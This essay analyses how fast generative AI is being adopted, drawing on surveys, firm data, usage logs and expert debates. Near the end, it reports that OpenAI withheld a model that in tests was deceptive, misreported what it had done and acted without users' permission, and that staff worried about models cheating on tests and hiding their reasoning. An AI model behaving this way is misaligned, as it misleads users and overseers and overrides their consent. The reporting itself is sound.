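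The estimate is also uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the central figure. Better scores on well-defined tasks are also an early stage of the chain and don't show how much faster Anthropic's customers put the resulting models to use.

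## Surveys and usage records of AI adoption

The developer records measure how much software people make with AI. For everyone else, researchers use surveys and usage logs to estimate how many people use AI and how much of their work they do with it. The most quoted figure comes from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). It puts generative AI at 53 percent adoption within three years of its mass-market introduction. Over the same span, the internet had reached about 30 percent and the personal computer 20 percent.

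The 53 percent covers only Americans aged 18 to 64 who answered the Real-Time Population Survey in 2025, though some press reports have treated it as a share of the world's population. The American figure of 28.3 percent in the same paragraph of the review is a separate estimate by Microsoft for the second half of that year. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts the share of the world's working-age population using AI at 16.3 percent before the first quarter of 2026 and 17.8 percent in that quarter.

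### Asking people and reading their computers

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) describes the American survey, which runs online. Respondents read a definition of generative AI with examples such as ChatGPT, and those who have never heard of it, about a quarter in 2024, count as non-users. The others answer yes or no to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and then to the same question about use outside the job. The wording copies questions that the US government has asked about computers since 1984, which makes the comparison with the PC possible. But it counts even occasional users, since someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe twice a year can truthfully answer yes.

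People who answer online surveys may also be unusually keen on technology. To check, Bick and colleagues put their questions to a second online panel and got almost the same result, 40.7 percent against 39.6. A Pew survey provides a better check because it drew its sample from postal addresses and included people without internet access. Pew found that 27 percent of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT by February 2024, and the online survey found 29 percent later that year. The online survey therefore doesn't seem to overstate adoption much.

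Microsoft's technical paper estimates AI use from anonymised records of computers that run its software, rather than from a survey, and scales them up to allow for other devices, phones and internet access. Someone who uses ChatGPT only on an iPhone doesn't appear in those records, so the estimate's accuracy depends on the scaling. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* describes the metric as imperfect but the strongest cross-country measure available. That is probably right for comparing countries. The survey is a better guide to the level of use in America, though a "yes" answer implies little.

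### Moving the starting dates

Stanford's comparison uses starting dates that Bick and colleagues chose, partly by asking ChatGPT when each technology's first mass-market product appeared. They date the PC from 1981, when IBM released its model, the internet from 1995, when the US government opened it to commercial traffic, and generative AI from 2022, when ChatGPT was released. They acknowledge that three popular home computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977. The internet's date is also questionable, since many Americans were already online by 1995.

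An alternative is to measure adoption from when enthusiasts could first get each technology. That was about 1989 for the internet. For generative AI it was 2020, when OpenAI let selected developers use its GPT-3 model.

| Technology | Share of Americans | Years from mass-market date | Years from enthusiasts' date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 53% in 2025 | 3 | 5 |
| Internet | about 30% in 1998 | 3 | 9 |
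| Personal computer | 20% in 1984 | 3 | 7 |

Generative AI leads on both counts, and by more on the second. The internet comes out ahead only if one mixes the two kinds of date, for example by counting AI from the 2017 transformer paper and the internet from 1995. By those dates, AI took eight years to reach 53 percent, while the internet reached 60 percent in seven.

The samples also differ. The internet figure covers all ages, while the AI figure stops at 64, which raises it by leaving out most retired people, who use AI least. The 1984 figure overstates PC use because the survey asked about any computer and so counted clerks at mainframe terminals. Neither difference is likely to account for a gap of more than 20 points.

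In the 2024 version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, almost all of AI's early lead over the PC came from outside work. After two years, 34 percent of adults used generative AI outside their jobs, while only 5 percent had used a computer at home after three. At work, the shares were 27 percent for AI and 25 percent for the PC. The 2026 journal version raises total AI use in late 2024 from about 40 percent to 45 percent and concludes that AI spread faster than the PC at work too. The lead at work is therefore small enough to depend on a revision of the data, unlike the much larger lead outside work.

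### Why firms' answers range from 18 to 78 percent

Business surveys disagree much more. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three American surveys from the end of 2025. In these surveys, about 18 percent of firms had adopted AI, 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI.

The share of firms that use AI, the share of workers who use it, and the share of workers whose employers use it can differ widely and all be right. Suppose a town has nine shops with ten employees each and an insurer with 210. Only the insurer uses AI, and only half its staff do. Then 10 percent of the town's firms use AI, 35 percent of its workers do, and 70 percent of its workers have an employer that does. Jobs in America are somewhat similarly concentrated in large firms. Firms with at least 250 employees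 are 0.9 percent of all firms but provide 56 percent of the jobs.

Allen thinks these differences in whom each survey samples and counts are probably the main reason the results vary. But the Census Bureau's data suggest that firm size explains only part of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed a special supplement to the bureau's business survey, covering November 2025 to January 2026, and also found that 18 percent of firms used AI. Weighting by employment, so that a firm with 1,000 workers counts a hundred times as much as one with ten, raises the figure to 32 percent. The 78 percent comes from a survey of senior executives that is weighted the same way, so weighting accounts for 14 points of the 60-point gap.

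Survey estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on how the question is worded. Until October 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. A restaurant that used a chatbot to write its advertisements could truthfully say no. In November the bureau changed the phrase to "any of its business functions", and measured adoption jumped from about 10 to 17 percent, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). A plot of the series that doesn't mark this change will show a sudden acceleration that never happened. Adoption under the old wording grew by 68 percent in the year to September 2025, which is a better measure of its pace.

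European statisticians instead show firms a list of eight AI technologies and ask which they use for any purpose. The St. Louis Fed estimates that this method would have found 34 percent of American firms using AI in early 2025, assuming they resembled European firms in how they answered. That is twice the share that the reworded American question found at the end of the year. Results may also depend on who responds. About one in ten people who answer the Census survey don't know whether their firm uses AI, and Allen suggests that executives may feel pressure to say that theirs does.

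### The measures side by side

According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, three-quarters of students, 41 percent of people in work, and 12.5 percent of retired and other inactive people used generative AI (OECD 2026). *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (Gibson 2026), a summary of the organisation's 2026 outlook, reports that in 2025 AI use reached 20 percent of firms with at least ten employees and 52 percent of those with at least 250. Among people aged 55 to 74, 87 percent used the internet but only 14 percent used generative AI. In that age group, 43 percent said they saw no need for it, and 12 percent cited a lack of skills.

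Those older adults already have the connection. More applications would reach them only if one of them did something they wanted. Recombination could help produce such an application, although the survey can't show whether it would.

Headlines often leave out what counts as use. Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* reports on a Gallup poll of 23,717 employees in February 2026. That half includes people who use AI only a few times a year, according to the answer options listed in The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026).

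| Who is counted | What counts as use | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults aged 18–64 | Says they use generative AI anywhere | May 2026 | 62% |
| US workers, same survey | Says they use it for their job | May 2026 | 45% |
| US employees, Gallup | Uses AI in their role at least a few times a year | February 2026 | 50% |
| World's working-age people, Microsoft | Use of a generative AI tool, estimated from device records | Early 2026 | 17.8% |
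| US working-age people, Microsoft | Same | Early 2026 | 31.3% |
| People in OECD countries | Says they use generative AI | 2025 | 37% |
| OECD firms with 10 or more staff | Uses AI | 2025 | 20% |
| US firms of any size, Census | Used AI in any business function | Winter 2025–26 | 18% |
| Same, weighted by employment | Same | Winter 2025–26 | 32% |
| US firms, executives' survey, weighted by employment | Firm has adopted AI | November 2025 | 78% |

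The first two rows come from Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), which uses the same American survey as Stanford's 53 percent figure. In August 2024 the shares were 45 percent for adults and 33 percent for workers, and they have since risen by about ten and seven points a year, respectively. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026), Gallup also found an increase at work, but a survey by Hartley and colleagues found a decrease.

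### First use

First use of AI varies widely between countries. In the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft estimated that 70.1 percent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI, more than twice the American share. Its next report, in September, covered 147 economies, and MediaPost reported it under the headline *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) puts use at 27.5 percent in developed countries and 15.4 percent in developing ones, a gap 1.5 points wider than in the second half of 2025. The newspaper attributes the divide to unequal access to the internet, digital skills and electricity. Being able to copy a model for free does not make any of these cheaper.

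AI's adoption lag was close to zero in most countries, and about one working-age person in six uses AI tools less than four years after ChatGPT's release. Individuals have started using AI faster than they did the PC or the internet.

It is much less clear that recombination was the cause. In the 2024 survey, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI. ChatGPT had been used by 28 percent of adults and Google's Gemini by 17 percent, and both were finished products that ran on their owners' closed models. Only 14 percent had used AI built into other software, such as Microsoft's Copilot, which is the nearest thing in the survey to a recombined product. A few companies supplied most of that early use themselves, without waiting for other developers to find new combinations.

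The speed of adoption is harder to judge for firms, because survey results depend heavily on the question asked. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that the share of firms with at least ten employees that use AI rose from 8.1 percent in 2023 to 20 percent in 2025, according to Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026). Executives in seven countries expect adoption to slow. In a mid-2026 survey summarized by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, only 4 percent of firms, on net, expected to go from using no AI to using some within three years. If they are right, most further growth among firms like theirs will have to come from firms that already use AI making more use of it.

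### How many working hours

About nine in ten American users of generative AI use it every week, but only a quarter use it every day, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. In a Gallup poll, 13 percent of employees used AI daily.

The American population survey also asks people how much time they spend with AI at work. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of employed adults who had used AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of all working hours in which people used AI rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent.

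Dividing AI-assisted hours by the number of weekly users separates growth in users from growth in use per user. AI assisted about 14.5 percent of the average weekly user's work hours in 2024 and about 16 percent in 2026, or six and a half hours of a 40-hour week. Hours per user rose by about a tenth, while the number of users rose by almost 40 percent. Most of the growth in AI-assisted hours came from new users, even though the models improved greatly over the same period.

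The survey then asks users how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports these extra hours as a share of all hours worked, including those of people who don't use AI.

| Quarter | Working hours saved |
|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 1.4% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.8% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 2.2% |
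| Q2 2026 | 2.2% |

Their 2024 paper used a standard model of the economy to convert savings of 1.4 percent of hours into a potential productivity gain of 1.1 percent. At the same ratio, savings of 2.2 percent would imply a gain of about 1.7 percent. Spread over the three and a half years since ChatGPT appeared, that is roughly half a percentage point a year, which would be hard to detect in national statistics because productivity growth often varies by more than that from year to year. Stanford HAI describes the evidence for the whole economy as early and mixed, as one would expect if the survey is about right.

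The survey could overstate or understate the gains from AI. Programmers in METR's first trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, so workers may overstate the time they save. Some may also spend the saved time on longer breaks, which would not raise output. But the survey question, like the trial, leaves out the value of things people would never have tried without AI.

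### Which tasks and which functions

The survey, reported by Equitable Growth, asked nearly 14,000 workers which of their occupation's ten most important tasks they perform and which of those AI regularly helps with. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But fewer than 3 percent of tasks are done with AI by more than half of the workers who perform them. The highest share is 61 percent, for reading documents for technical information, and the share is zero for driving trucks and collecting specimens from patients.

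What AI can do explains only part of this pattern. Researchers predicted from the content of the job that 61 percent of medical secretaries would use AI, but only 17 percent do, probably because they handle confidential records. Within most occupations, some workers use AI while others with the same tasks do not, and age, education and sex explain little of the difference. People who have used AI for at least six months use it for more tasks than newer users do, which suggests that each worker has to learn what it is good for. If so, extensive use depends partly on experience, which can't be distributed the way software can.

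Firms that adopt AI also tend to use it narrowly. In the Census supplement, 57 percent of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing (52 percent), strategy (45 percent) and IT (41 percent). Only 18 percent of firms had adopted AI, but workers used it in 23 percent of firms, because some employees use AI that their firm hasn't adopted. In 65 percent of the firms where workers used AI, they used it for at most three tasks. Two-thirds of adopters said AI assisted their workers' tasks, and only 2 percent had cut jobs because of it.

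Firms that used AI more broadly also performed better, but that doesn't show AI was the reason, since well-run firms may find it easier to introduce. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that differences in AI use between America and Europe, and among European countries, are closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage workers to use AI.

Smaller firms tend to buy a finished AI product without building on it. OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 small and medium-sized firms in 12 countries. According to EntNerd's *OECD Study*, 61 percent used at least one AI application, but 76 percent of those users were "novices" who relied on simple tools for isolated jobs. The sample was not representative, so the 61 percent can't be compared with the 20 percent in official statistics. The share of novices is more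 informative, because firms keen enough to answer a survey about digital tools are probably ahead of the rest, and most of the AI users among them were still novices.

### Codex inside and outside OpenAI

Usage logs don't depend on what people remember. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, analysed records of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, up to 11 June 2026. They compared people with personal accounts, people with business accounts and OpenAI's own staff. The team were OpenAI employees and paid contractors, so they had data that outsiders lack, but OpenAI had an interest in the result.

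| | Personal accounts | Business accounts | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | under 1% | 17.3% | almost all |
| Codex's share of the text that Codex and ChatGPT produced | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who used a skill in the past week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

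The number of people using Codex each week grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. The share of personal users who had sent at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more also rose, from about 2 percent in December 2025 to about 26 percent by May 2026. An AI classifier estimated those hours, so the trend is more reliable than the percentages themselves. Share of text is a poor measure of use because an agent writes a great deal while it works, which is how fewer than 1 percent of personal users could account for 16.5 percent of the text.

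Skills are the part of the study closest to recombination. A skill is a folder of written instructions for a particular job, sometimes with scripts and reference files, which Codex loads when the job comes up. An accountant could write one for the monthly expenses report and send it to colleagues. Skills are components as easy to copy as software libraries, and people who can't program can write them. The share of weekly Codex users who used a skill rose from 5.4 percent on 1 March 2026 to 26.6 percent on 11 June. Probably few organisational routines from the age of electricity spread as fast.

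The 26.6 percent includes skills that come installed with Codex, such as image generation, so it overstates how many people reuse one another's methods. It also covers only Codex users. In business accounts, 17.3 percent of active users had used Codex in the past month, and 30.4 percent of weekly Codex users used a skill, so at most about 5 percent of all active users could have used a skill in a given week.

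Much of the growth came from custom skills, which people write for themselves or their team. Johnston and colleagues found that these were most common inside organisations, where they record things such as a team's writing standards or the format of a recurring report. A competitor could easily copy these skills but would have little use for them. The most valuable skills may therefore be the ones least useful to other firms, which would limit how far copying can spread deep use of AI between firms.

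### Deep use

Deep use of AI spread within OpenAI far faster than that of any earlier technology in this history. In January 2026 its legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex. By early April Codex produced about 20 percent of their AI output, and within another month about 75 percent. Johnston and colleagues compare this with factory electrification and argue that cheap experiments may let new ways of working spread faster this time.

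The comparison is reasonable, but OpenAI resembles a new factory designed around electric motors more than an old mill. Its staff had no usage limits, knew the product well, and had training sessions and managers who wanted them to switch. Many business customers could use the same agent, but it produced 1.9 percent of their average legal worker's AI output. So the obstacle outside OpenAI is mostly something other than the software. The logs don't show whether OpenAI's lawyers finished their work any sooner.

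The survey data on the American workforce as a whole cover less than two years, which is too short a period to predict when deep use of AI will become common. If the share of working hours assisted by AI keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, it will pass half in 30 to 35 years. If it keeps growing by the same percentage, it will pass half in seven or eight. The data fit both paths equally well, so deep use could spread slowly even though first use spread at the fastest rate on record. Electric motors took about 36 years from their first use in factories to supply half of the power there. Counted from ChatGPT's release, AI would take about as long on the first path and 11 or 12 years on the second. The comparison is loose because hours of work and units of power are different things, and half of all hours may be out of reach while so many jobs involve driving, lifting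 or caring for people.

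## Expert arguments and forecasts about the speed of AI's spread

The survey data fit either a slow or a fast path to deep use of AI, so experts have to argue on other grounds about which is more likely. Some expect AI to avoid most of the delays that slowed the spread of electricity and computers. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to face the same delays and its economic effects to take decades.

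### The case for fast spread

People who expect AI to spread fast usually argue first that the equipment is already in place. A factory had to install wires and motors before it could use electric power, whereas an AI company can offer a new model to anyone with a phone on the day it is ready. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this point. In a September 2025 guide to their views in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they compare AI with dial-up internet in the 1990s, when households waited for PCs to get cheaper, got some practice at work or at a friend's house, and signed up a few years later. They think the lack of such a wait has probably made AI's diffusion slightly faster. They also think it has made that diffusion feel much faster than it is, because people have to decide about each new use as soon as they hear of it.

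Another argument is that AI can do much of the work of connecting systems. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, spring 2026) describes products, including ChatGPT, that developers made by attaching generative AI to something else. Before ChatGPT, people used OpenAI's models through Python programs or a website aimed at developers. Its conversational interface made the models accessible to everyone else. Since then, developers have connected models to office software, robots, and the systems that handle medical appointments and insurance claims. Coding agents can now write much of the connecting code.

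Steve Newman considers a bolder version in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's work. Earlier technologies, such as electric motors in cotton mills, forced firms to rearrange jobs around them, but a flexible enough AI might adapt itself to the job. If an insurer's claims office runs on software from the 1990s, connecting a conventional new tool might mean replacing that software. An agent could use the same screens as a clerk, so the office would not have to change anything. Once one agent had learned the job, the insurer could run a thousand copies of it.

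This is probably the best argument for expecting AI to break the historical pattern, but it depends on agents working reliably in an unfamiliar office and on people choosing to use them. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed*, from August 2026, cites a global PwC survey in which only 6 percent of workers were using AI agents.

### An invention that speeds inventing

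Baily and colleagues also ask whether generative AI makes research itself more productive. Economists call such a tool an invention in the method of invention, and the microscope is the standard example. Such a tool can raise growth for longer than one that only makes existing work more productive. If every office adopts a tool that raises output by 5 percent over ten years, annual growth is about half a percentage point higher for those ten years and then falls back. A better microscope keeps producing gains because scientists keep making discoveries with it.

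They describe several ways generative AI could play this role. It can fill in damaged parts of an image, such as a telescope's picture of a distant galaxy. It can extract opinions from huge collections of text, simulate a factory or a patient so that researchers need fewer physical trials, and draft grant applications. They leave open whether the drafting saves time once someone has checked the results.

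Baily and colleagues have only weak evidence that this is already happening. The number of AI-related US patents rose by about half around 2018 and 2019 and has stayed near that level, but the rise came three years before ChatGPT, and these patents cover inventions in AI rather than inventions made with AI's help. About 60 public companies a quarter mention AI alongside research in calls with investors, which shows interest more than results. Scientists use Anthropic's Claude heavily relative to their share of jobs, which is better evidence, though it doesn't show how much more they discover. Baily and colleagues call all this suggestive, which seems right.

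They also list reasons for caution. Engineers had the transistor and the basic principles of computer design by the end of the 1940s, but the productivity surge that economists credit to information technology came some fifty years later. Data centres are an irreversible investment, so companies that overestimate demand could end up with far too many. The digital inventions of recent decades are already part of the productivity trend. If their effect is fading, generative AI has to make up for the loss just to keep productivity growth at its current rate, so AI could spread quickly without a visible rise in that rate in national statistics.

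One of their doubts was whether a model trained on text could discover fundamental laws or had only useful tricks. That doubt looks weaker now, because within months AI was settling famous open problems in mathematics. But mathematicians can check a proof with a computer, while chemists still have to make and test a new molecule.

The most extreme form of the argument is that AI will speed up research on AI. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Scott Alexander predicted that AI would start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and that the resulting models would make any list of things AI can't do irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI can't remove the external obstacles to its use by improving its own design. Even if a model could write its successor in a week, some uses would still have to wait for a clinical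 trial or a change in the law. They concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. METR estimated in October 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace, mostly because of AI, which makes the loop more plausible than it was when the two sides first argued. But the estimate covers a company that builds AI, and the two sides disagree about how fast AI will spread everywhere else.

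### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that it is comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect it to change a great deal. They divide its path into four stages: inventing methods, building products, early adoption, and the adaptation of organisations, laws and norms. Each stage has its own speed limits. They stress that their prediction of slow effects doesn't depend on AI progress stalling.

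At the stage of invention, AI has to learn from the real world. The chess program AlphaZero became better than any human after about three hours of playing against itself, because a computer can play out a game and score it exactly. Self-driving cars, by contrast, took more than two decades, because engineers learn what is wrong with a car's software by putting it on the road. Newman recalls that Waymo's cars once crowded into a parking lot for idle vehicles and honked at one another in the middle of the night. Much business knowledge is also unwritten, so a model can't learn it by reading.

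The reply is that coding resembles chess more than driving, since a computer can run a program and check whether it works. A model that gets very good at coding might also learn general skills, such as planning, that carry over to other fields. Progress since 2025 in mathematics and coding supports this reply. It is less clear whether the skills carry over to work that nobody can score quickly.

Building products is difficult because a model may not reliably do what it is capable of doing. The hospital software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Better models should make fewer such mistakes, but a hospital still has to test a tool on its own patients, which takes just as long if the tool is free.

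Early adoption depends on how quickly people learn. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that deployment is not diffusion, since hundreds of millions of people had access to the models but hardly any used them. Use rose sharply after OpenAI released GPT-5 with a feature that decides when to use the thinking model, which partly undermines the example. Some of the earlier low use was due to a badly designed menu rather than slow learning, and OpenAI could fix the menu for everyone at once. But that fix didn't require anyone to work differently, whereas most deep uses of AI would.

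They also object to a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. The chart compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until friends join, and with Netflix, which required a subscription and began with a limited catalogue. ChatGPT apparently took about another year to add its next 100 million users. That suggests the early growth came mostly from curiosity, though adding 100 million users in a year is still very fast.

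Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption in safety-critical work to lag decades behind invention. The American Medical Association found that a majority of doctors used AI, but much of that use was for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 percent in 2023 to about 12 percent in 2024. These figures predate the strongest models, so they show that early adoption was slow but not that it will stay slow.

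Adaptation is the stage at which technology matters least. American air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the harm from the delay is obvious. Newman suggests that fast movers could force adaptation, as Uber did when it disregarded taxi laws, because cautious firms would have to follow or lose their customers. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that competition can also waste the gains. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write longer arguments, each has to keep up with the other and the court is no better off, so adoption would rise without increasing output.

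Part of their thesis is a recommendation. They think society can and should use liability law, regulation and shared norms to keep people accountable for what AI does. That makes the thesis hard to refute, because fast and careless adoption would count as a bad choice by society as well as a failed prediction. They call its core claim, that benefits and harms come when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it, almost a tautology. Evidence can, however, test the claim that deployment takes decades.

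### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, apply the argument to the occupation in which AI has advanced furthest. They compare software work to a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to build, designing and writing the code, and delivering the result, which includes testing it, maintaining it and taking responsibility for it. AI has compressed the middle layer and left the outer two largely unchanged.

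Suppose a clinic wants an online booking system. An AI agent may write it in an afternoon, but somebody still has to ask whether patients may cancel on the day of the appointment, which doctors see children, and what happens when two people get the same slot. If the system then loses a week of appointments, the clinic will want to be able to call a person.

They rely mainly on the GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues, contrasting its eightfold rise in lines of code with only 30 percent more releases. Supervised agents produced the eightfold rise, but the 30 percent is the total for three generations of tools. Supervised agents alone raised releases by 20 percent, so a like-for-like comparison would support the argument slightly better.

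They also cite a 2019 review of earlier studies, which found that developers spent between 9 and 61 percent of their time coding. That range is too wide to show whether instant coding would be a small change or would transform the industry. If coding takes 9 percent of a developer's time and becomes instant, the developer finishes about 10 percent more work. If it takes 61 percent, the developer finishes about two and a half times as much.

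SWE-chat, a data set on how open-source developers use coding agents, suggests that the outer layers still matter. Only 44 percent of the agents' code survived into the developers' saved changes. When developers accepted code without reviewing it, they introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of people working without AI. The developers in the data set volunteered to share their records, so they may not be typical.

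Critics can reasonably answer that the outer layers are also changing, since agents already help with testing and review. On decisions, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that once AI can make some kind of decision, it can do so equally well for every competitor, so people move on to harder decisions that still give a firm an advantage. This may be true, but it describes how firms compete, not how much work they get done. If AI made nine-tenths of today's decisions well, software would appear much faster, whatever people did with their time.

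Accountability is a firmer limit, though it may require less labour than they suppose. A company director signs the annual accounts without checking every invoice. If reliable records and insurance let an engineer answer for software in the same way, the delivery layer could shrink without disappearing. The safeguards for accounts took a long time to build, and software has hardly any equivalents.

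Narayanan and Kapoor support their case with job figures. Since March 2025 New York State has asked companies that announce mass layoffs whether AI was a cause. By late May 2026 only Nespresso had ticked the box, for 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers. Companies fill in the form themselves, however, and AI is more likely to slow hiring than to cause layoffs. Economists at the Federal Reserve estimate that employment of software engineers is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would without AI.

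### Radiology and forecasting as tests

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years. The profession has kept growing, and Narayanan uses it as a case study in how jobs survive predictions that AI will replace them. He notes that its survival doesn't seem to depend on any particular skill at which radiologists beat AI.

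Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), an opinion column, quotes Hinton's June 2026 explanation that hospitals order more scans when AI makes reading them cheaper. Hinton had also pictured all radiologists as being like a former student who only interpreted scans and never talked to people. He estimates that regulators have approved about a hundred AI systems for interpreting scans.

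The case supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about jobs, but it is poor evidence about how far AI has spread. Suppose 20 radiologists each read 50 scans a day, and AI lets them read 75. If the hospital's scans rise from 1,000 to 1,500 a day, it still needs 20 radiologists, even though AI has changed every hour of their work. Measuring AI's spread requires knowing what share of scans radiologists read with AI and how much time it saves them.

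Their essay also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections, because the outcomes depend so much on chance. That prediction has been tested, probably much sooner than they expected. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The article also reports that a July analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute put AI level with superforecasters, the people with the best records.

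If the best human forecasters are already close to the limit of what can be predicted, AI could match them but not pull well ahead. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander gives about 70 percent odds that AI will go far beyond the best people. The case for a limit relies partly on a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 percent for sports and 6 percent for film takings. Alexander points out that leagues go to great lengths to keep sport unpredictable, so a small gain there is weak evidence about politics. AI may still be weaker at some forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier AI did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?", which policymakers most need answered.

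Good forecasts are now a cheap component because AI can produce them almost immediately, while hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Using AI forecasts requires no new wiring or buildings, and few regulations restrict it. If ministries and companies still rarely consult these forecasts in a few years, Narayanan and Kapoor will have underestimated the technology but been right about how slowly institutions use it.

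### Models that stay inside the company

All these arguments depend on people being able to get the models. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan in September, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. On 18 November, OpenAI acknowledged that its safety requirements had delayed the model and led the company to pause some training, Inc. Russia reports.

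Six days later the news site Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic doubted whether their companies could safely release their strongest models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises the two main worries, which are that models rewarded in training for passing tests can learn to cheat on them, and that the most advanced models increasingly conceal their reasoning. Some staff think the problems are fixable, while others want training to stop. Outsiders can't judge how serious the danger is, because they can't examine the models and Axios didn't name its more than two dozen sources.

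The recombination argument fails at its first step when a company withholds a model. Outsiders can at least build products on a closed model that the company has released, but not on one it keeps internal. Only the internal model's results get out. An unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and any mathematician can now build on the proof, but nobody outside Anthropic can use the same model on a different problem.

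The companies are also considering a middle option, offering their strongest systems only through business, scientific and mathematical applications, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Customers would get a finished product but not the underlying component. As with the closed online services that competed with the Web, this would lose the surprising uses outsiders find.

How much AI companies slow the spread of AI by withholding their strongest models depends on which side is right about the obstacles. Most firms use the released models for only a few tasks. If habits, laws and unwritten knowledge are holding them back, a stronger model would make little difference. If a sufficiently capable agent would adapt to their work, the withheld models may be the first that can. The AI companies can also use those models for their own research, so invention could speed up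 inside a few laboratories without AI use speeding up elsewhere.

The episode supports one part of the normal-technology thesis and challenges another. Narayanan and Kapoor expected companies to hold back AI that they can't control, because customers don't want a product that acts without permission, and OpenAI did hold its AI back. They also wrote that controlling AI didn't seem particularly hard and needed no scientific breakthrough, but the employees in the Axios report evidently disagree. Competition may weaken companies' restraint too, since a company that delays can lose customers to one that doesn't, and no binding agreement covers the industry.

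### How the forecasts fared

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including Todd's own. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, and only AI company leaders overestimated it, by a small margin.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
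| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (the scenario *AI 2027*) | about $65 billion (Anthropic) |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
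| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (median of AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

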